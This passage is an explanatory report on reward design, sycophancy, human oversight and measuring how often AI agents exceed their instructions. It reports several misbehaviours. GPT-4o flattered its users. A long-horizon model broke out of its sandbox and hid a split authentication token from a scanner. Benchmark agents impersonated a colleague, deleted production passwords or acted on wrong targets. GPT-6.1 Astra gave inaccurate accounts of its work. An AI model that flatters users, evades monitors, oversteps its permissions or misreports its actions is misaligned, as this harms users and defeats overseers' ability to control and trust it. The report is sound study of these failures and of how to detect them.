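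OpenAI has not published the weights, but a simple example shows how this can happen. Suppose the main signal scores an honest answer 0.3 points above a flattering one. Adding user ratings favours the flattering answer by 0.2 points, and a second change favours it by another 0.2. Testing each change separately would show the honest answer still ahead by 0.1, but with both changes it falls 0.1 behind and training starts to favour flattery.

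Before launch, the update did well on OpenAI's offline evaluations (fixed sets of test prompts) and in A/B tests with a small number of users. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, discourages such behaviour. But none of the evaluations used to approve launches measured sycophancy.

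OpenAI had to choose between the testers' impressions and the metrics. It launched because the users who tried the model liked it, and later called this the wrong decision. The A/B tests were a weak check on this change because they relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. If those ratings favoured flattery in training, they would probably favour it in the test too.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see from early use that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that accompany each conversation, to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday it began restoring the previous model, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, so even a few days exposed many people to the update.

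Outsiders could not easily tell whether the reward or the instructions had caused the problem. According to Fortune (2025), a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted the system prompts from before and after the rollback and found changes that could explain the flattery. But OpenAI had edited the prompt to reduce flattery, so the two versions could have differed in this way even if the reward alone had caused the flattery.

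OpenAI said it would treat behaviour problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence was qualitative. It also promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process, give more weight to hands-on testing, let some users try updates early and announce even subtle changes. These are sensible responses to what went wrong, but the accounts describe them only as commitments and contain no evidence of how well they work.

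Several inspection methods could probably have exposed the problem earlier. This is an inference, because OpenAI's accounts don't describe using them, and researchers published most of them later. The easiest would have been to score pairs of honest and flattering answers under the old and new combinations of signals. If the flattering answers moved ahead under the new one, developers would have known about the problem before training. After training, they could have asked the model to rate the same poem for a user who liked it and for one who disliked it, as Gaebler and colleagues did.

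Both tests require someone to suspect sycophancy first, as OpenAI already did. A search for a rubric that predicts the combined reward, as in ARGO, could have revealed a preference for agreement even if no one had suspected it. Developers could also have compared the features of highly rated and poorly rated answers in the feedback data. OpenAI could still have launched on schedule, but a measured preference for flattery would have been harder to dismiss than a tester's feeling that something was off.

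### Monitoring a whole sequence of actions

Some faults appear only when a model works for much longer than it did in its tests. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that was designed to work alone for very long periods and had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. During limited internal use, the model behaved in ways that existing evaluations had not revealed, and OpenAI paused access to it.

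In one case, the model was working on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public challenge to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. Its instructions were to post its results only on the company's Slack, but the challenge's rules asked for a pull request on GitHub, a public code-hosting site. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox and then opened the pull request. Earlier models had given up on this step.

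The table of causes includes two conflicting sets of instructions, a sandbox that allowed something it was meant to prevent, and the model's tendency to keep trying. Repairing the sandbox would have fixed only one of these, and a persistent model might have found another weakness.

In another case, a scanner blocked the model from using an authentication token, which works like a password. The model split the token into two pieces, disguised them and rejoined them when the program ran, so the scanner never detected the complete token. A reviewer who looked at one step at a time could easily have approved the work. The whole sequence made the purpose clear, especially since the model stated in its comments and reasoning that it was avoiding the scanner. A monitor could have more trouble recognizing such a workaround if the model gave no reasons or false ones.

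OpenAI therefore built a monitor that reviews the model's entire sequence of actions while the model works. If the monitor finds signs that the model is bypassing a limit, it can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue. OpenAI also turned the incidents into new evaluations and gave users a better view of long sessions. It had found that models were worse at remembering instructions during long runs, so it trained the model to retain them. Changing training, permissions and supervision together is appropriate when a fault has several causes, but it makes it harder to tell how much each change helped.

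OpenAI tested the monitor by recreating a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be low severity. OpenAI didn't report a catch rate or false-positive rate, and the model didn't always repeat its original behaviour in the replays.

The severity ratings may also partly reflect luck. One missed action, a command to kill every process the model had permission to stop, timed out before it could run, and its rating may have taken that into account. The harm the command could have done is a better guide to what a monitor needs to catch.

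OpenAI restored limited internal access and reported several weeks later that it had observed no serious attempts to get around the safeguards. That is encouraging, but it covers only detected attempts. OpenAI deliberately made the first version of the monitor cautious and has since adjusted it to interrupt less. Each adjustment could let more attempts through, so developers should rerun the replays after each one.

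### When people's criteria change

People may judge the same work differently later, even if neither the model nor the reward has changed. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) watched nine practitioners write criteria and grade the output of a language model that picked out names from tweets. Grading led participants to change their criteria, which the researchers call criteria drift. Two participants at first failed any output that contained something other than a proper noun, but after seeing more outputs, they wanted to require only that most items be proper nouns.

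In a study by Shankar and colleagues, five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of mistake. One participant twice gave an output a bad grade just to stay consistent with earlier grades. If developers train a reward model on such grades, early and late examples may follow different rules, and the grades don't show which rule is current. Shankar and colleagues suggest letting people reassess earlier outputs after they change a criterion.

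Revising a criterion doesn't always improve it. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) raises the possibility that people are fitting their criteria to the outputs they are reviewing. Developers can check for this by applying the new wording to outputs that nobody had read before the revision.

Standards can also shift gradually across a large group. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied about 1.26 million votes cast on Chatbot Arena between May 2023 and August 2024. They included only pairs of models that hadn't changed, and voters didn't know which models they were judging. The share of votes for "both are bad" averaged 17.1% over the period and rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. For 14 pairs with many votes in both years, it rose from 15.5% to 23.3%.

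The share also rose by 1.90 points a month among votes from the same network addresses, so new voters were not the only reason for the increase. Yet in 2024, when voters did choose a winner, they chose the stronger model about as often at the end as at the start. Chen and colleagues can't tell whether voters expected more or noticed more flaws. Either way, voters' relative preferences were more stable than their judgements of whether an answer was acceptable.

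Old thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings therefore need care, because a developer who combines ratings from several years may be mixing different standards. Pairwise choices, which the Bradley–Terry model uses, seem to remain valid for longer, though the data cover chat answers and not agents' work. Chen and colleagues found that they could remove most of the shift in one model's ratings by measuring how votes on other unchanged models had moved in the same month, which reduced the average increase from 1.40 points a month to 0.19.

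Human raters' standards can also loosen over time. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025), researchers adjusted an LLM evaluator to match people's ratings of scientific ideas, then used it to select new AI-generated ideas. People rated the new ideas 0.29 points higher than the earlier ones, but their ratings of an unchanged idea rose by 0.44 points over the same period. After correcting for this, the researchers found no improvement (−0.16 points, 95% confidence interval −0.77 to 0.45). Without the unchanged idea for comparison, they could easily have mistaken the higher ratings for better ideas.

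Developers who supervise agents can do the same by including a few old traces in every round of review. If reviewers now score these traces differently, their standard has changed. If only the scores for new traces have changed, the agent or its tasks have probably changed. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) similarly proposes scoring the same reference responses repeatedly during training to see whether a criterion's meaning has changed in practice. This measure still needs testing, according to the survey.

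When the standard has changed, developers have to decide whether to follow it. Chen and colleagues point out that users' needs may really have grown, and recommend reporting scores by both the fixed standard and the current one. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* describes a service whose human raters and LLM judge follow the same written guidelines, so one revision updates both. The service compares the judge and each rater with the raters' majority verdict, and allows the judge more error in weeks when the raters disagree more. If the judge drifts too far, developers revise its rubric, have people review the new version before it goes live, and keep the old one in case they need to restore it.

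A change to the reward takes longer to affect the agent. A new rubric applies from the next round of scoring, but a policy trained on the old one keeps its learned behavior until developers retrain it. Until then, they may need to change the agent's permissions or instructions.

### Duties under the EU AI Act

European law will require some of this work for high-risk AI systems, including certain systems used in employment and education, but probably not for most coding agents. Under the EU AI Act's *Article 113*, the rules on human oversight apply to stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 December 2027. They apply to AI built into regulated products from 2 August 2028, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a law firm's summary of the amendments that postponed both dates. The EU AI Act's *Article 72* also requires providers to follow a written plan for collecting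 and analysing data on a system's performance throughout its lifetime. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation* lists this monitoring duty as in force since 2 August 2026, but it may have little practical effect at first because the monitoring is meant to check compliance with requirements that don't apply until 2027 or 2028. The European Commission has until 2 September 2027 to issue guidance and a template for the plan.

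## Measuring how often agents still exceed their instructions

After changing a reward or a permission, developers need to know how often the agent still goes beyond what users asked for. They have to define what counts as going too far, count how many chances the agent had to do it, and measure how much harm resulted and how much work people did to prevent it.

### What to count

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) specifies a task by its goal, the conditions that must stay true throughout, the actions the agent may take and its budget. An agent can reach the goal and still break the specification by taking one unauthorised action.

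One of their examples comes from a simulated software company. An agent had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner for the location of a code repository, then copy the repository and start a server. The task gave it no authority to change user accounts, but it used its administrator rights in the company chat to rename its own account "Alex Turner". It then sent the question to somebody else and spent 81 turns waiting for a reply.

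Only two of the agent's 98 actions changed anything in the outside systems. It renamed the account and sent the misdirected message. If the renaming counts as one violation, the agent broke its limits in about 1% of all its actions, or in half of those that had outside effects. A long task full of harmless reading can therefore make an agent look safe. A better measure divides violations by opportunities, the points at which the agent could have taken an unauthorised action with consequences. An agent that can't reach the shared server has no opportunity to delete branches there, so its clean record there isn't evidence of restraint.

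Before a run, developers should write down what the agent may do. If the instruction is "clean up old branches", they might allow the agent to list every branch and delete merged local ones, but require it to ask before deleting anything on the shared server. *Overeager Coding Agents* defines an overeager action as one that the prompt doesn't authorise, explicitly or implicitly, and that either changes something or reads from a sensitive location such as a folder of login keys. This definition excludes anything the agent intended but didn't do. If a product has permission checks, developers should also count the attempts those checks stopped, because the agent may repeat them somewhere with weaker checks.

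### Vague targets and shared systems

Ji and colleagues used the 69 tasks in the UnderSpecBench benchmark to study vague instructions. Each task has 32 versions of the instruction, for a total of 2,208 prompts. The versions combine four levels of clarity about the intended action, four levels of certainty about the target, and two levels of possible damage. After each run, a program compares the environment with its earlier state and checks whether the agent made the intended change, acted on a wrong target, or exceeded the necessary scope, for instance by using too broad a command.

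The researchers tested five combinations of model and harness. The table gives the pooled results for the clearest and vaguest instructions, and for contained and far-reaching damage.

| What varied | Agent acted | Only the intended change, when it acted | Wrong target, when it acted | Exceeded scope, when it acted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended action: clear → vague | 72.3% → 58.5% | 50.9% → 29.4% | 31.9% → 50.4% | 47.3% → 66.3% |
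| Target: unique → several candidates | 70.9% → 59.5% | 67.9% → 8.6% | 9.6% → 75.1% | 31.4% → 87.0% |
| Possible damage: contained → shared or production system | 65.5% → 64.0% | 42.4% → 43.0% | 37.3% → 37.6% | 54.9% → 54.3% |

Agents did worst when the target was uncertain. They became somewhat less likely to act, but when they did act, they were usually guessing which object the user meant. Greater possible damage had almost no effect on whether they acted or how accurately. However, the test varied possible damage only through wording, and at only two levels, so agents might still respond to other signs of danger in a real production system.

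The type of system mattered more than the warnings in the prompt. Agents exceeded the scope of their instructions in 59.8% of runs on deployment and traffic control and 77.2% of those on infrastructure and monitoring, compared with 14.4% to 37.6% on the other seven types. Changing a traffic rule or a capacity limit often affects services the user never mentioned, while deleting the wrong branch affects only that branch.

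The rate of clarifying questions ranged from 1.7% for DeepSeek-v4 to 44.5% for Claude Haiku 4.5 in Claude Code. Agents asked more often as the target became less certain, but not as the possible damage increased. Ji and colleagues suggest that a missing target gives the agent a specific question to ask, while a warning about damage doesn't. The rate also depended on the harness. Codex-5.1-mini asked in 31.8% of runs in OpenAI's Codex and 10.5% in OpenCode, an open-source harness, perhaps because Codex has a dedicated way to ask. A change in how often an agent asks therefore isn't necessarily caused by its reward.

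The paper's headline figure, that 55.8–67.8% of runs violated a boundary, covers only runs in which the agent acted. Across all runs, the range is 27.0–46.3%. The two measures can rank agents in opposite orders. DeepSeek-v4 overstepped in 46.3% of all runs and Codex-5.1-mini in Codex in 32.6%. But DeepSeek acted in 83% of its runs and Codex in only 48%, so among runs with an action, DeepSeek's rate was about 56% and Codex's 68%. The rate across all runs is more relevant to a user who gives vague requests, because it includes runs in which the agent stopped instead of acting.

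Neither figure estimates how often agents overstep in everyday use, because the benchmark includes equal numbers of prompts at each level of vagueness. Among runs in which agents acted, they overstepped in 32.1% when the request had a unique target and 91.4% when the request was vaguest. If nine in ten actions followed requests with a unique target and the rest followed the vaguest ones, the overall rate would be 38%. With an even split, it would be 62%. Developers can estimate the mix of requests from their own logs and weight the results accordingly.

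Unclear policies are another common reason for agents to exceed their authority, but UnderSpecBench doesn't cover them. *AM-Bench* (2026) tests them more directly. It distinguishes ambiguous from missing information about the goal, context and constraints, and one of its conditions leaves out restrictions or authorisation requirements.

### Frequency and severity

*Overeager Coding Agents* uses a generator called OverEager-Gen to build scenarios in which an agent can complete an ordinary request safely but also has a chance to overstep. Three scripted agents (cautious, moderate and overeager) test each scenario, which enters the benchmark only if the cautious agent triggers fewer violations than the overeager one. The benchmark contains 500 scenarios and about 7,500 runs with four coding agents and six models.

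The share of runs with an overeager action ranged from 0.2% to 27.7%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 27.7% of runs in Claude Code but 1.1% in OpenHands, which asks before continuing. OpenHands still completed slightly more tasks, 74.8% compared with 69.9%, although its results exclude runs that timed out.

The earlier result about consent, a rise of 17.1 percentage points, came from runs with GLM-4.6 on 76 scenarios chosen for that comparison. Across the benchmark's full set of scenarios, where other features also varied, the difference between giving no limits and stating them explicitly was only 2.6 percentage points. Clear limits probably help a lot on some tasks and little on most.

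Frequency alone can also rank agents' risk incorrectly. In Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 overstepped more often than GLM-4.6 (27.7% compared with 12.8%) but had fewer critical violations (14 compared with 39). In one critical violation, an agent deleted the only copy of a production system's passwords. Developers should report how many violations occur at each severity level, because an average can hide a few critical violations among many minor ones.

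Measuring how often agents exceed their instructions also requires checking the rules that flag violations. Two people reviewed 50 runs, 25 of which the benchmark's rules had flagged. Their labels supported 19 of those flags, and the six false alarms all came from one type of scenario. The reviewers found no violations that the rules had missed, but they could see the rules' verdicts, which may have influenced their labels.

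Choosing harder scenarios produces higher rates of overeager behaviour. *SNARE* (2026) adapts its scenarios to draw out this behaviour and finds it in 19.51% of harmless tasks, compared with an average of 10.8% in the OverEager-Gen benchmark. The two tests also use different sets of models, so scenario choice may not explain the whole difference.

### Why flagged sessions give no overall rate

Records of actual use avoid the artificial mix of tasks in a benchmark, but they have other problems. Anthropic, for example, compared flagged Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 and found serious unrequested harm in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. The comparison covered only accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. The grading model scored harm from 0 to 10. A score of 7, the threshold for these figures, meant damage such as deleting rows from a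 production database, and 10 meant irreversible harm to a whole company. The model also scored how explicitly the user had asked for the action.

Anthropic found a gap in the same direction at every severity level it tested. It didn't publish the number of sessions, so outsiders can't calculate the uncertainty.

These percentages don't apply to all sessions. The overall rate of severe harm is

P(harm) = P(flagged) × P(harm if flagged) + P(not flagged) × P(harm if not flagged)

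Anthropic reports only the chance of harm among flagged sessions. Suppose each mode has 100,000 sessions, and the safety systems flag 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto-mode sessions. The reported percentages would then give 63 harmful manual sessions and 72 harmful auto-mode sessions, so auto mode would have more harmful sessions even though its flagged sessions were less likely to be harmful. Unflagged harm would add to both totals.

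The users of the two modes may also differ. People who work on production systems may choose manual approval because mistakes there can do more damage, which would raise the rate of severe harm in that group even if the approval prompts helped. Auto-mode users may give the agent longer tasks, with more opportunities for harm in each session. To compare the modes fairly, Anthropic could randomly assign willing users to a mode and grade a random sample of all sessions.

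### The human work behind a reliability target

An agent may rarely cause harm only because people check much of its work. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measures how much human review different agents need to meet the same target. The study tested 16 agents on 750 clinical audits, such as deciding whether an intensive-care patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a scan. Each agent gave a verdict and its confidence. A policy accepted verdicts above a confidence threshold and sent the rest to a person.

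The reliability of the whole arrangement is

reliability = share accepted × accuracy of accepted verdicts + share reviewed × success rate of reviewers

The researchers chose each agent's threshold on half of the cases and tested it on the other half. An agent qualified if the one-sided 95% lower confidence bound on its reliability was at least 76%.

| | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without review | 72.8% | 72.5% |
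| Cases sent to a person | 39.2% | 29.6% |
| Estimated reliability with review | 82.8% | 85.6% |
| Lowest reviewer success rate that still meets the target | 80.5% | 67.7% |

The agents were almost equally accurate alone, but Sonnet 5's confidence better predicted which of its verdicts were wrong. About 84% of its accepted verdicts were right, compared with about 78% of GPT-5.4's. For every 1,000 audits, GPT-5.4 needs 96 more reviews than Sonnet 5, which adds 16 hours of work at ten minutes per review.

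Chatrath and colleagues assumed that reviewers would resolve 90% of the cases correctly, but nobody reviewed them. That assumption looks optimistic given the experiments in which people missed many of an agent's errors. If reviewers resolved only 75% correctly, Sonnet 5 would still meet the target, but GPT-5.4 would not.

A single target is also a rough basis for comparing agents. Both agents exceeded 76%, partly because the researchers aimed five points above the target when choosing thresholds. Some agents also use only a few confidence values, which leaves few possible thresholds. Qwen-3.7-Plus and MiniMax-M3 were equally accurate on their own, and Qwen's confidence was the better guide to errors. But Qwen needed a review rate of 61.9%, compared with 33.9% for MiniMax. Comparing agents across several targets would be fairer.

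Besides using stated confidence, a human or automated reviewer could choose what people review by looking for evidence in the trace that the agent has made an error. In 68 of the 95 failed runs that Wang and colleagues examined, the trace contained such evidence before the run failed, and agents acted on it in only seven. However, a language model identified this evidence, and no human checked its findings. The study also included no successful runs, so it doesn't show how many false alarms this method would cause.

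These studies concern finished answers, which someone can correct before anyone relies on them. When an agent deletes files, the decision to involve a person has to come before the action. Developers should record the number of prompts, the time people spend on them and the work needed to repair mistakes.

### The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra

Tests of whether a model stays within its authorised scope can affect whether a company releases it. In September 2026, OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to add to ChatGPT and Codex in October. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that, in internal tests, the model sometimes continued without asking permission, used external tools when this was unsafe, and gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done.

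The model had also become less likely to give up on difficult tasks. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between that persistence and staying within the user's limits. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that OpenAI planned to investigate the cause of the decline and continue refining the model. A reward that favours finishing tasks could produce this pattern, but press accounts of the decision don't identify a cause or give rates of unauthorised actions.

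In tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, the earlier GPT-6 Astra completed unauthorised attacks on simulated software suppliers in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*. GPT-6 Astra sometimes reasoned that an action was outside its permitted scope and took it anyway. The institute ran these tests without OpenAI's standard safeguards, and the model may have recognised that the targets were simulated. The rates therefore apply to that test setting and don't measure how often the released product attacks anyone.

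### Following one reward change into use

None of the studies described so far traces a single reward change through to what an agent does for its users. Gaebler and colleagues changed weights and trained policies, but tested only single answers. UnderSpecBench and OverEager-Gen test finished agents whose rewards the researchers couldn't change. Ji and colleagues propose rewarding agents for asking when the target is unclear and acting when it is clear, but didn't train an agent this way.

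Lack of access is probably the main obstacle. Outside researchers can run benchmarks, but the companies hold the rewards, the training systems and the records of use. Companies also tend to change the model, harness and permissions together, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of one weight. Severe mistakes are rare enough that even a large company would need a long trial to measure how often they happen.

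A study could test the change from the branch-cleaning example, which raises the weight on "deletes only what the user clearly asked for" from 2 to 4.

1. Write down the authorisation rules, outcomes and analysis before training.
2. Use reinforcement learning to train three policies on each reward, with different random seeds. Keep the starting model, prompts and amount of training the same.
3. Test all six policies on new tasks with clear and unclear targets, first without permission checks and then with them.
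4. Randomly assign consenting users to one of the policies. Give everyone the same harness and permission mode.
5. Record every proposed action that could change something, whether it went ahead, and how much time people spent on it.
6. Have people who don't know which reward was used grade a sample. If they read half of the deletions and 1% of the file edits, count each deletion twice and each edit 100 times when estimating the totals.

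The main outcome would be the number of unauthorised proposals per opportunity. The researchers would also report their severity, along with completed tasks and unnecessary questions, since a policy that always asks would exceed its authority less often but would be of little use. Comparing the groups at each stage would show where an effect disappeared.

| Stage | What to compare | Likely explanation if the groups don't differ |
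|---|---|---|
| Reward | Rankings of the same traces | The new weight is too small to change what training favours |
| Tests without permission checks | Unauthorised actions | The policy didn't learn the new preference |
| Proposals in actual use | Unauthorised proposals per opportunity | The change didn't carry over to users' requests |
| Completed actions in actual use | Unauthorised actions that went ahead | Permission checks were already stopping the actions that the new reward prevents |

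For an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

opportunities, where p₁ and p₂ are the rates under the old and new rewards. Detecting a fall from 1% to 0.5% takes about 4,700 opportunities per group. For a fall from 0.01% to 0.005%, the number is about 470,000. Both are minimums, because actions by the same user or policy aren't independent, and three policies per reward give only a rough idea of how much results vary between training runs.

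The researchers could therefore measure ordinary overstepping in use, but to measure the most severe kinds they would have to rely mostly on tests with planted opportunities to overstep. Both groups should keep the rules that block catastrophic actions. The researchers can still count a blocked proposal as a violation, and they should agree beforehand on how many severe proposals would end the trial early.
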